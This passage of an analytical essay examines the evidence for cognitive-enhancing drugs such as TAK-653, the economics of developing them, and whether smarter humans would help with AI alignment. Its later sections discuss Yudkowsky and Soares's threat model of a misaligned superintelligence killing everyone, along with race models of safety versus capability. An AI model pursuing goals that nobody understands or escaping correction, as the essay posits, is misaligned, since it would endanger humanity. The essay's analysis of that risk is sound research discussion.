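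Cortex and Helicon together spent around $180 million, at least seven times Altman's highest estimate of what the whole enhancement field receives in a year. This is good evidence that competent people have tried to improve memory with drugs. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because all these companies were looking for drugs for patients. The sum is also small for the industry, which often spends more on a single drug.

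### TAK-653 and the claim of 7 IQ points

Enthusiasts now place more hope in newer compounds, above all TAK-653, also called osavampator. Takeda designed it as a safer modulator of the AMPA receptor. Older modulators also activated the receptor slightly on their own, which may cause seizures. *Strictly regulated agonist-dependent activation of AMPA-R is the key characteristic of TAK-653* reports that the new drug hardly activates the receptor on its own. It improved two kinds of memory in animals, and rats had convulsions only when the peak level in their blood was about 400 times higher than an effective level.

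The best published test in healthy people is *Central nervous system effects of TAK-653* (Dijkstra, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2022), a crossover trial in which 24 presumably rested volunteers, all but one of them men, took a placebo, 0.5 mg and 6 mg of the drug on separate days. The 6 mg dose made them slightly better, by 1.7 percentage points, at using a joystick to keep a dot inside a moving circle. Earlier studies had found about the same gain with 60 mg of caffeine, the amount in a small cup of coffee, and a gain of 4.2 points with dexamphetamine.

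The only test of thinking in the usual sense was the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Dw629 had written that TAK-653 sped up performance on it. In this trial, the 6 mg dose made no difference, and people on the 0.5 mg dose were slower and less accurate when word and colour conflicted. Dijkstra and colleagues think the low-dose result was probably chance, which is reasonable because they made 24 comparisons with placebo without correcting for the number. They treated seven as significant, using a lenient threshold that would produce two or three by chance.

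The trial did not measure intelligence, so none of this rules out a gain. But the evidence for a gain of up to 7 IQ points is very poor. If people's scores on two IQ tests have a correlation of 0.8, the change between tests has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points (15 × √0.4). Even if the drug does nothing, 23% of people will score at least 7 points higher the second time. The usual practice gain of 3.4 points raises that to 35%. In an online group where people with good results are the most likely to post them, such reports would appear even if the drug had no effect.

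The drug is now being developed to treat depression. Neurocrine Biosciences, which licensed it from Takeda, tested it in 183 adults whose antidepressants had not worked well enough. According to Clinical Trials Arena, patients on 1 mg improved by 4.3 points more than those on placebo after 28 days, and by 7.5 points more after 56 days, on a scale that runs to 60. MedPath's *Neurocrine Biosciences Advances Osavampator to Phase 3 Following Positive Depression Trial Results* reports that five final-stage (phase 3) trials began to enrol in 2025. BiopharmaWatch still listed the drug as in phase 3 in April 2026.

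If the FDA approves it, doctors will be able to prescribe it off-label to healthy people, and the trials will have produced safety data from many more people than any enhancement study could afford to enrol. Those data may be of little use to enthusiasts, though, because 1 mg helped depressed patients, whereas tracking improved only at 6 mg. Dijkstra and colleagues went no higher than 6 mg because monkeys had had seizures at higher blood levels, though volunteers in earlier studies had tolerated up to 18 mg. The level of the drug in the blood also takes up to two days to fall by half, so in someone who took 6 mg every day it would build up to roughly three times the level produced by a single 6 mg dose. Trials at 1 mg would be a poor guide to the safety of taking 6 mg daily.

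### The other compounds enthusiasts cite

SAGE-718 acted on the NMDA receptor as TAK-653 does on the AMPA receptor, so it was the closest drug to what Dw629 wanted, though it was not specific to NR2B. Sage Therapeutics' early studies in healthy volunteers mainly tested its safety and its interaction with ketamine, which blocks the same receptor. In a first small study of people with Huntington's disease, everyone took SAGE-718 and their scores rose, though practice and hope may explain the gains. Sage then ran placebo-controlled trials in Parkinson's, Alzheimer's and Huntington's disease. The main outcome in the Parkinson's and Alzheimer's trials was a coding task from a standard intelligence test, in which people match symbols to numbers against the clock. All three trials failed in 2024, and the company dropped the drug.

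| Compound | Target | Results in patients | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAK-653 (osavampator) | AMPA receptor | Less depression | Phase 3 for depression |
| SAGE-718 (dalzanemdor) | NMDA receptor | No benefit in three placebo-controlled trials | Dropped in 2024 |
| BPN14770 (zatolmilast) | One form of PDE4 | No benefit in Alzheimer's; better language scores in 30 men with fragile X syndrome | Further trials in fragile X |
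| TAK-071 | M1 muscarinic receptor | Better overall cognition in a small Parkinson's trial, but no steadier walking, the main outcome | Not on the market |

BPN14770 blocks only one form of PDE4, and only partly, to avoid the nausea that made older inhibitors hard to take. Cyclic AMP levels seem to be low in fragile X, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, so the result there may come from correcting a deficit. Some evidence in healthy people comes from roflumilast, a PDE4 inhibitor that doctors already prescribe for lung disease. In a 2018 crossover trial in about 20 healthy young adults, the lowest of three doses improved immediate recall of words, but the two higher doses did not. This could be another inverted U or a chance result.

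Muscarinic drugs strengthen one part of the acetylcholine system. Merck's MK-7622, which works much like TAK-071, failed as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. But in 2024 the FDA approved a muscarinic drug, xanomeline combined with trospium, for schizophrenia. It seemed to improve thinking mainly in patients whose thinking was most impaired at the start, which is not promising for healthy users.

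Most drugs that look good in animals and small early studies fail later, and the same is true of the compounds that enthusiasts list. But nobody has given any of these four to a large group of rested, healthy adults with a full battery of tests, and the companies had no commercial reason to.

### Costs, patents and liability

Most explanations for drug companies' lack of interest begin with how often new drugs fail. Companies tested 244 compounds against Alzheimer's disease between 2002 and 2012, and only one reached the market. *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?* attributes the industry's retreat from psychiatry around 2010 to a lack of successful new compounds, which made the business too risky. AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline cut their psychiatric research in 2010. The retreat came at a bad time, because changes in public funding had made academic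 scientists in many countries more dependent on companies.

Failure rates alone cannot explain why companies avoid these drugs. In an industry survey covering 2011 to 2020, about 6% of neurological drugs that entered human trials won approval, compared with 8% of all drugs and 5% of cancer drugs. Companies still invest heavily in cancer drugs because insurers pay very high prices for those that work. The industry has also partly returned to psychiatry. For example, Bristol Myers Squibb paid $14 billion for the company that developed xanomeline-trospium.

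Patents are a more specific obstacle. Methylphenidate and amphetamine lost patent protection decades ago, and cheap modafinil has been on sale in the United States since 2012. If a company spent $30 million proving that one of these drugs helped rested adults, it could get three years of exclusive rights to the new use in the United States, but doctors could still prescribe another firm's identical pill at a fraction of the price. So nobody has a financial reason to test the drugs scientists know most about. This doesn't apply to a new molecule, which a company could patent.

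Insurers generally pay only for treatment that is medically necessary, so healthy people would have to buy an enhancer themselves. That limits its price. The drug would also have to compete with supplements and with coffee, which costs very little and does about as well as modafinil in some trials. *Nootropic supplement launches go lifestyle-first as brain health broadens* (Nicolle, 2026) describes cognitive health as one of the fastest-growing supplement categories. Scientific American notes that some companies have sold a failed drug, or one that never completed its trials, as a supplement or "medical food". Selling such products looks more profitable than spending ten years on trials.

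Liability is another deterrent. Patients who sue over a side effect often have to show that the drug caused their problem and not the disease, but a healthy user has no disease to blame. About 6 million Americans took the diet-drug combination fen-phen before doctors linked it to damaged heart valves in 1997, and Wyeth, which sold part of the combination, set aside more than $20 billion for claims. That is over $3,000 per user, probably far more than most of them spent on the pills. An enhancer with a rare, serious side effect could lead to claims on a similar scale against a company that sold it to millions of people.

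### What Cephalon did with Provigil

Modafinil shows how a company can profit from demand for enhancement without proving that the drug enhances anyone. Cephalon launched it as Provigil in 1998 for narcolepsy. Cortex Pharmaceuticals estimated that about 50,000 Americans had the condition, yet Provigil's sales reached about $1 billion a year by the end of the 2000s. If only people with narcolepsy had taken it, sales would have come to $20,000 per person a year, several times the price of a year's supply.

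Part of the growth came from new approvals, especially for shift workers. But a study of American prescriptions from 2002 to 2009 found that 89% of patients on modafinil had no diagnosis for which the FDA had approved it. Many had depression or multiple sclerosis, so most were probably not healthy people trying to improve their thinking. The figures show large demand for a drug that keeps people awake, but the size of the market for one that makes them more intelligent remains unclear.

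Some of this promotion was illegal. Scientific American reports that Cephalon paid nearly $444 million to the federal government and two states for promoting three drugs, including modafinil, for unapproved uses. The sum was less than half of one year's Provigil sales. To keep its monopoly, Cephalon had also paid four makers of generic drugs to stay out of the market until 2012. In 2015 its new owner, Teva, agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle the resulting case.

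Cephalon therefore had little reason to run a long trial in rested, healthy adults. Doctors were already prescribing the drug off-label, so a good result would have added some sales and the right to advertise, while a bad result, such as an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, might have discouraged people from taking it.

### Lifestyle drugs and brain implants

Other drugs have succeeded without insurance cover, which suggests that healthy people's unwillingness to pay is not the main obstacle. Americans and Europeans pay for cosmetic Botox themselves, and it brought in about $2.7 billion in 2024. Viagra's sales peaked at about $2 billion a year. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, told Scientific American that people in the industry recognise that a successful cognitive enhancer "could be the best-selling pharmaceutical of all time".

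Users of Botox or Viagra can see within hours or days that the drug has worked, which is not true of any current cognitive enhancer. Someone whose IQ rose by 3 points would have no way of noticing, and might well prefer an amphetamine that only made her feel smarter.

Weight-loss drugs are an even better comparison, because the same molecules went from unattractive to highly profitable within a few years. After fen-phen, investors regarded the field as dangerous, and the drugs that followed typically reduced body weight by about 5% and sold poorly. Semaglutide reduces it by about 15%. Novo Nordisk's sales of it for obesity passed $8 billion in 2024, partly to people who paid for it themselves. The parallel is imperfect because obesity is a recognised disease, but liability, side effects and reluctant insurers mattered much less once the benefit was large. The company found semaglutide through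 its work on diabetes, not by looking for a weight-loss drug.

Investors also fund speculative work on the brain. Neuralink, which makes a brain implant, raised $650 million in 2025, at least 26 times what Altman thinks all work on enhancement by drugs and supplements receives in a year. Merge Labs, a start-up backed by OpenAI that hopes to link brains with computers, raised about $250 million in early 2026. Both companies' technologies may take longer to help healthy people than a pill would.

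Investors have some good reasons to treat brain implants and memory drugs differently. Some patients badly need an implant, which can let a paralysed person move a cursor, and insurers may eventually pay for it. Anyone can see it work in a single patient, without a trial of several hundred people. Its backers can then hope to sell it to healthy people. A memory drug could also start with patients, in its case people with dementia. Cortex, Helicon and Memory Pharmaceuticals all tried something similar, but their drugs did not help the first group of patients enough to go further. This comparison suggests that investors are deterred more by doubts about the drugs than by a dislike of enhancement.

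### A simple expected-value calculation

Whether a new drug is worth developing depends on demand, the chance of success and the cost of trials. The following figures are illustrative, but they show which matters most.

Suppose a company hopes to find a drug that adds about 3 IQ points. Laboratory work and the first human tests cost $50 million per molecule. Half of all molecules go on to a mid-stage trial, which also costs $50 million, and 15% of all molecules reach final trials, which cost $400 million because a drug for healthy people needs a lot of safety data. One third of those succeed, so each molecule has a 5% chance of success overall. The expected cost per molecule is 50 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.15 × 400 = $135 million.

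If the drug succeeds, 2 million people pay $500 a year for it. That is $1 billion in yearly sales, similar to Provigil near its peak, and the company keeps 60% of it as profit. Sales begin after eight years and last for ten, until the patent expires. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar of profit in each of those ten years is worth a total of $2.87 today, so success is worth $1.72 billion. A 5% chance of success is therefore worth $86 million, and after costs the company should expect to lose $49 million.

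Suppose the company instead looks for a drug that adds 15 points, which 20 million people would buy at $1,000 a year. Success would be worth $34.4 billion. The expected cost in the table is the same, although fewer attempts would probably reach the expensive final trials.

| Assumptions | Expected value of sales | Expected cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-point drug | $86 million | $135 million | −$49 million |
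| Same, with twice the demand | $172 million | $135 million | +$37 million |
| Same, with twice the success rate in final trials | $172 million | $135 million | +$37 million |
| Same, at half the cost | $86 million | $68 million | +$18 million |
| 15-point drug, 1 chance in 100 | $344 million | $135 million | +$209 million |
| 15-point drug, 1 chance in 1,000 | $34 million | $135 million | −$101 million |

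For the small gain, any of the three assumptions could determine whether the company expects a profit. Demand is probably the weakest, because most people would not pay $500 a year for an effect they can't feel when coffee is available. With 200,000 customers instead of 2 million, the company would expect to lose $126 million, and no plausible saving on trials would offset that loss, so the usual economic explanation works well in this case.

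For the large gain, whether a company should invest depends almost entirely on the odds of success. The company breaks even at about 1 chance in 250. Doubling the cost of trials would raise that only to about 1 in 125, while informed people could easily disagree about the odds by a factor of 100. Someone who shares Dw629's view might put them at 1 in 50, while someone who takes Algernon's law seriously might put them at 1 in 10,000 and would be right not to invest.

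Even an investor who put the chance of success at 1 in 100 might hesitate. Ten separate attempts would cost $1.35 billion on average, and there would be a 90% chance that all ten failed. A large drug company could survive that loss, but its managers would have to defend a decade of failures to shareholders, and most venture capital funds would have to return their investors' money before the first drug reached the market. A government or a very rich philanthropist would be better placed to fund the attempts, particularly since much of the benefit of a more intelligent population would go to people who never bought the drug.

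## Whether smarter people would make AI safer

A large rise in human intelligence could benefit people who weren't enhanced, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it might save their lives. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like today's methods. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they propose making some people intelligent enough to solve AI alignment.

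### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* argues that alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers are very unlikely to solve it on the "first critical try". Engineers usually learn from failure, as when they design a better bridge after one falls down, but nobody would survive to correct a superintelligence that had the wrong goals.

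Researchers would therefore have to know in advance whether their solution worked, and people are bad at judging this. Yudkowsky and Soares cite alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. Some people do better. Albert Einstein worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, with very little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own biases and stop being systematically overconfident.

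An alternative is to have AI do the research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its solution was safe. There is less need for smarter people if AI systems too weak to be dangerous can do most of the work in steps that people can check, but smarter people would still be very useful if checking is the hard part.

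Some people would rather trust enhanced humans than AI because humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI might have goals that nobody understands. Smarter people might also negotiate better treaties and write better policies, even if they never solved AI alignment. And if human scientists were already making rapid progress in medicine and technology, companies would have a weaker excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI.

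Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to enhance researchers depends on a halt to AI development. They expect enhanced researchers to need years or decades, and they don't think those researchers could win a race against the AI companies. Anyone who cites the proposal in support of a drug therefore has to explain how governments would stop AI development for long enough. Yudkowsky and Soares are also unsure whether enhancement would work, and recommend it as one option among several.

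### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen gives a shorter argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk, which includes human extinction). He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest possible, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

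He takes this reasoning from *The Reversal Test*, in which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They ask anyone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad overall whether lowering it would be good. Someone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Only a few levels of intelligence would have better consequences than the levels just above and below them, so it would be surprising if the present level were one of them.

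Several arguments could meet this challenge. Evolution might have set a trait at its best level, as it probably did with heart size. The change might not be worth the trouble of making it, which could be true of switching the United States to metric units. Or the possible losses might be much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord think none of these arguments succeeds against raising intelligence.

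They support this with a thought experiment in which a poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage, but a safe gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to offset it. Nearly everyone would accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will end up more intelligent than they were originally unless someone adds more poison. Hardly anyone would want to add it, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison. But Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord missed a way to meet the challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

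Benson-Tilsen applies the test to a single risk, which makes it less convincing. Someone can think that lower intelligence would have reduced the risk from AI, because a less intelligent humanity might never have invented computers, and still think it would have been terrible for other reasons. Benson-Tilsen could answer that computers already exist, and that people who became less intelligent now would be worse at controlling them. That may be right, but it needs its own evidence.

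Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test gives a less definite answer for large changes, because they could overshoot the best level. Benson-Tilsen is mainly interested in gains of 30 to 50 IQ points.

### Reasons to expect intelligence to favour safety

Two of Benson-Tilsen's other arguments are more specific to AI. The first is that good outcomes usually require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to build an AI that causes havoc than one that benefits people. The second is that AI developers can try again after each failure, whereas safety researchers may get only one attempt at the system that matters most. For both reasons, he expects extra intelligence to help safety more.

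He also suggests that smarter leaders of AI companies might understand the danger and stop. He admits that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Von Neumann's career is a reason for doubt. He helped develop the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and few people understood better what they could do, but he feared the Soviet Union more. The head of an AI company might similarly fear a rival more than the technology.

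Enhanced people could also change the minds of others. AI researchers can dismiss critics as ignorant of the technology, but this would be harder if many obviously more capable people, who understood AI better, almost all said it was too dangerous to build. This would work only if the enhanced people agreed, and today's most accomplished AI researchers disagree about the danger.

### The race between safety and capability

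In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists reasons why enhancement might increase the risk from AI. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some make him hesitate. The most obvious is that smarter people would also build dangerous AI sooner.

He distinguishes large training runs that scale up proven ideas from speculative research into new ones. Speculative research would benefit more directly from smarter people, because it is limited more by a lack of good ideas than by a lack of money. It is also harder to regulate, since people can do much of it on ordinary computers. The companies behind the large training runs would benefit indirectly, because they can afford to recruit the most intelligent people.

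A simple model shows when a drug would matter. Suppose that at today's pace, solving alignment would take S years and building dangerous AI would take C years. A drug makes everyone who takes it faster by a fraction g. If a share a of safety researchers and a share b of AI developers take it, alignment finishes first only if:

(1 + a × g) / (1 + b × g) > S / C

If the two shares are equal, the left side is 1, and the drug makes both projects finish sooner without changing which finishes first. The table assumes, for illustration, a drug that makes people 20% faster.

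| Who takes the drug | Years to solve alignment | Years to dangerous AI | Which finishes first with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 21, falling to 17.5 | 20, falling to 16.7 | AI, as before |
| 60% of safety researchers, 20% of AI developers | 21, falling to 18.8 | 20, falling to 19.2 | Alignment, which would have been second |
| The same shares, with a harder alignment problem | 30, falling to 26.8 | 20, falling to 19.2 | AI, as before |
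| Everyone, but half of alignment work gets no faster | 19, falling to 17.4 | 20, falling to 16.7 | AI, which would have been second |

Limiting the drug to safety researchers helps only if safety research and AI development would otherwise finish at about the same time. If alignment would otherwise take 30 years, it would still take 25 with every safety researcher and no AI developer taking the drug. Safety researchers would probably also struggle to keep a useful pill to themselves, since an AI company could easily buy it for its staff. Benson-Tilsen assumes that everyone would have access to any enhancement, partly because restricting it seems unfair and impractical.

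The last row is based on Benson-Tilsen's worry that extra intelligence would help alignment research less than AI development. AI developers can run many experiments and combine the results, so a thousand fairly clever people can all contribute. Alignment researchers can run fewer useful experiments, because the most important problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet. They must also understand why earlier approaches failed before they can contribute, and they depend more on patience, humility and judgement, which a drug that raised IQ might not improve.

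He adds that building an aligned superintelligence would require most of the advances needed to build a dangerous one. If so, S is always larger than C, and alignment work can't finish first in an open race, however the drug is distributed. This agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that AI development has to stop first.

### Rare insight and time outside research

The model treats research as a quantity of work, but alignment might instead depend on an insight that very few people could have. Suppose only someone with an IQ above 160 could make the breakthrough, and there is currently a 1% chance each year that one of them will. The chance of a breakthrough within 20 years is then 18%. If IQs follow a normal distribution, adding 3 points to everyone's IQ would more than double the number of people above 160 and raise the yearly chance to about 2.3%. Even if AI then arrived after 16.7 years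 instead of 20, the chance of a breakthrough by that time would be about 32%. Adding 15 points would multiply the number of people above 160 by about 43.

This example may overstate how useful small gains are. Yudkowsky and Soares think the necessary level may exceed that of anyone who has ever lived, and 3 points probably wouldn't get anybody there. Speculative AI research may also depend on rare insights, in which case the drug would help both alignment and AI development. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment benefits most from a larger number of extremely intelligent people, while AI development also benefits from a larger number of fairly intelligent ones. If he is right, a drug with a small effect could easily do more for AI development than for alignment.

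Governments also need time to act, and a drug may not save them much of it. Suppose countries would need 18 years to agree on a treaty to stop dangerous AI, mostly for persuasion and negotiation. If the AI takes 20 years to build, the treaty comes in time. If everyone takes the drug and the AI takes 16.7 years, a treaty that still takes 18 years comes more than a year too late. A drug that speeds up all research equally could therefore increase the risk even if research projects finish in the same order.

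If the treaty stopped AI development before the drug arrived, the same drug would help, because only safety research would continue. The drug's effect on safety may therefore depend more on when it arrives than on how strong it is.

Benson-Tilsen's general reply to the speed-up objection is that society has a serious problem if it directs so many talented people into dangerous work, and that solving this problem may require more intelligence. That could be true in the long run, but the drug would speed up AI development as soon as developers took it, while social reform might take decades.

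### Whether enhancement would change people's values

Enhancement could change what people want as well as what they can do. The people who chose to take a new enhancer might also already be unusually reckless or overconfident. Benson-Tilsen worries that enhanced people might trust their own judgement too much, particularly if they formed a close group and stopped noticing each other's mistakes. Other people might find it harder to tell when the enhanced people were wrong or lying.

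He compares the danger to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult. The child would do a great deal of harm unless it also had an adult's self-control. Humanity may be in a similar position if its intelligence grows faster than its wisdom.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that modestly enhanced people would keep ordinary human motives. They accept that a group in charge of building superintelligence might try to seize power, so they suggest starting with people who are visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly and having them work in a well-designed institution. These precautions suit a small, supervised team but wouldn't apply to a pill that anyone could buy, which is the situation Benson-Tilsen assumes.

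The objection has some force for drugs because many of them act on motivation. A stimulant might help an AI developer keep working on a project without making her any more likely to ask whether she should. But if the drug's effects wear off, she could stop taking it for a month and see whether she still agreed with her decisions. That check wouldn't work if the drug had permanently changed her brain.

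### People who want to do harm

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a different objection in 2008. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people.
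3. In a population as large as humanity, some people will want to do this unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. No sufficiently powerful way of making people more moral is likely to exist soon.
5. Faster scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse" until such a method exists.

Harris disputes the first step. He gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, who in 2009 helped overpower a man trying to set off a bomb on a plane carrying 290 people, and probably saved them all within minutes. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that hardly anyone gets such an opportunity, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card.

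Persson and Savulescu seem to be right that doing good is harder than doing harm. Benson-Tilsen agrees, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that doing good needs the extra intelligence more. Which conclusion is correct depends on what limits each side. If terrorists already know how to make a weapon and lack only the materials, extra intelligence mostly helps the people trying to stop them. But if they lack the knowledge, it could help them enough to succeed.

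Harris also argues that cognitive enhancement is one of the best ways to make people more moral. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which clearer thinking can correct. Carter and Gordon similarly argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) that the two kinds of enhancement are hard to separate. But better reasoning won't stop someone who intends to cause harm.

Fenton points out in *The perils of failing to enhance* that researchers may need cognitive enhancement to discover how to make people more moral. Persson and Savulescu largely accept this. They say they never asked anyone to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and that they want research on both cognitive and moral enhancement. But their earlier language was sometimes stronger. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes them as writing that the growth of knowledge would be "instrumentally bad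 for us on the whole".

In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese suggest a compromise in which regulators would first allow cognitive enhancers only for scientists trying to develop moral enhancement. Once those scientists succeeded, other people could have the cognitive enhancers if they accepted the moral ones too. This would be very difficult to enforce with a drug that is cheap to make and easy to post.

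Persson and Savulescu include AI among the technologies that people could use to destroy life on Earth. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a well-meaning company could kill everyone by mistake. Screening out malicious people would do little to prevent that. Moral enhancement might help if it made developers more willing to give up money and fame, but they still wouldn't know whether their system was safe.

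### What evidence would help

One reader who commented on part 2 estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and observed that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Later estimates in the same discussion were lower, though still at least a million. The observation is weak evidence that intelligence does little for strategic judgement, because few people of any ability work on a given problem. It would be more informative to see whether the ratio of people working on AI safety to people working on AI development changes as ability rises.

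A survey of AI researchers could test this more directly. If researchers who scored higher on reasoning tests were more worried about AI and more willing to turn down dangerous projects, that would support Benson-Tilsen's hope that smarter leaders might stop. All the researchers would need to have heard the same arguments, or the survey might only measure who had read about the subject. Pay could also distort the result, since the richest companies can hire the most able people whatever those people think of the risk.

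Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that smarter people would know when they were wrong is easier to study, and the evidence is mixed. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that people with higher scores on reasoning tests predicted political events somewhat more accurately. But Keith Stanovich and colleagues reported in 2013 that more intelligent people were about as prone as others to favour evidence for their own side. Neither finding is much evidence about people smarter than Einstein, because there are no such people to test.

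Researchers could also add suitable tests to a drug trial. Volunteers would get one attempt at each of several difficult problems, some containing a hidden flaw, and would state how confident they were before learning the answer. A drug useful for alignment should help people find the flaws and make their confidence more accurate. If it only raised their confidence, or made them work faster without noticing more mistakes, it would probably be more useful in work where people can fail and try again. The trial could also measure volunteers' generosity and willingness to take risks, both on and off the drug, to check whether it changed their values.

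## Whether drugs could help enough and in time

A drug could make people smarter and still do little to help with the arrival of advanced AI, because the gain might be too small or come too late. Benson-Tilsen dismisses nootropics in one word, "weaksauce". He wants to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 205, a level that roughly one person in a trillion would reach naturally. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he argues that getting through the arrival of advanced AI probably requires solving philosophical problems that no one now alive could solve in the few decades available.

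### How large a gain the argument needs

The method Benson-Tilsen expects to work is germline engineering, in which a baby grows from a cell with many gene variants linked to higher intelligence. He calculates that it could add more than 50 IQ points. For adults, his optimistic upper estimate for editing genes in the brain is 30 to 45 points. He is also interested in electrical links between brains, or between distant parts of one brain. He thinks links within a brain would need more than a million connections to have a major effect, but current implants have fewer than 10,000.

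He considers simulating a scanned brain on a computer especially dangerous, because even partial success could be a major advance in AI. Nootropics are at the bottom, along with brain training and good sleep.

Some of his reasons for expecting less from gene editing in adults also apply to drugs, such as the loss of childhood learning windows.

Yudkowsky and Soares set a similarly high standard, hoping for researchers more capable than Einstein. The website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a reading list on enhancing adults that covers gene editing and brain–computer interfaces but not drugs.

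A drug with the average effect of methylphenidate would contribute almost nothing to Benson-Tilsen's goal, even if the whole world took it and the effect on test scores were a true gain in intelligence. This conclusion rests on a rough calculation, which assumes that IQs follow a normal distribution even at the extremes, something nobody can check. On that assumption, the expected number of people alive with an IQ above 205 is about 0.01. Adding 3 points to everyone's IQ would raise that number to 0.04, adding 15 points would raise it to about 8, and adding 50 points would raise it to about a million.

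### What a small gain would do

Small gains matter more to someone who thinks today's best researchers are nearly good enough. About 0.135% of people have an IQ above 145, which is three standard deviations above average. If a drug added 3 points to everyone's IQ, 145 would be only 2.8 standard deviations above the new average, and 0.26% of people would exceed it. In a country of 340 million, the number of people above 145 would rise from about 460,000 to 870,000.

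That calculation assumes that people at the top gain as much as everyone else. The stimulant trials give some reason to doubt this, because weak performers often gained more than strong ones. Suppose someone with an IQ of 100 gains 3 points, and the gain is a tenth of a point smaller for each IQ point above 100 and a tenth larger for each point below. Someone at 130 then gains nothing, and someone at 145 loses 1.5 points. The average still rises by 3, but the standard deviation falls from 15 to 13.5, and the share of people above 145 falls from 0.135% to 0.093%.

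If people who did worse on the drug stopped taking it, the top of the distribution would stay about where it started, but few of them would notice a loss of 1.5 points, especially on a drug that made them feel sharper. To find out whether very able people gain, researchers would have to recruit only such people and use tests hard enough for them, because an average from ordinary volunteers cannot show this.

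If able researchers each gained 3 IQ points, their output might rise by about 4%. In 1990 John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch estimated that in highly complex jobs, one standard deviation of performance is worth about 48% of average output. A gain of 3 IQ points raises job performance by about 0.08 standard deviations, and 0.08 × 48% is 3.8%. For a team of 100 researchers, that is like hiring four more. A funder could do that instead, although the drug might cost less and would help if good candidates were scarce.

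### How long a drug takes

Drugs that act on the brain are unusually slow to develop. Kenneth Kaitin and Christopher Milne of Tufts University reported in Scientific American in 2011 that such a drug spent 8.1 years in human trials and 1.9 years awaiting approval. Six to ten years of laboratory work beforehand brought the total to about 18 years. Klotho has been no faster. The first planned trial of the protein in people comes more than 12 years after the 2014 finding.

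Finding a new use for an existing drug takes less time. In 2004, Ted Ashburn and Karl Thor estimated that it takes 3 to 12 years, compared with 10 to 17 for a new drug of any kind. Some of that work may be unnecessary for enhancement. Doctors can already prescribe an approved drug off-label, so a researcher who wants to take one needs only a convincing trial. That trial might take two years, including ethical approval, recruitment, testing and analysis.

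AI could shorten the laboratory stage by suggesting molecules and predicting which ones are toxic. It would do less to speed up human trials, because it can't shorten the time needed to follow participants. If AI cut the laboratory work to two years and changed nothing else, a new drug would still need about 12 years.

### How soon AI may arrive

Forecasts of AI progress vary widely, but many are shorter than that. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics, and he thinks the persistence and ability to combine known ideas that helped it there are also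 useful in AI research.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, giving 2040 as his median date for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He disagrees with faster forecasts mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself rapidly with a fixed supply of computer chips. He still gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up until AI surpasses every human expert, before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%.

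The table shows the chance that a drug arrives before such AI if work starts at the beginning of 2027, assuming that the drug works and that the yearly chance of the AI arriving is constant.

| Even odds of the AI arriving by | Approved drug, retested in 2 years | Drug starting human trials now, 10 years | New drug, 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| 2040 | 90% | 59% | 38% |

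The 2040 row somewhat favors drugs, because a constant yearly chance gives only a 10% chance of the AI arriving before 2029, half of Erdil's figure for an intelligence explosion. Most new drugs also fail. Only about 6% of neurological drugs that enter human trials are approved, which lowers the 59% to less than 4%. Those approvals are for treating a disease, which does not require making anyone smarter.

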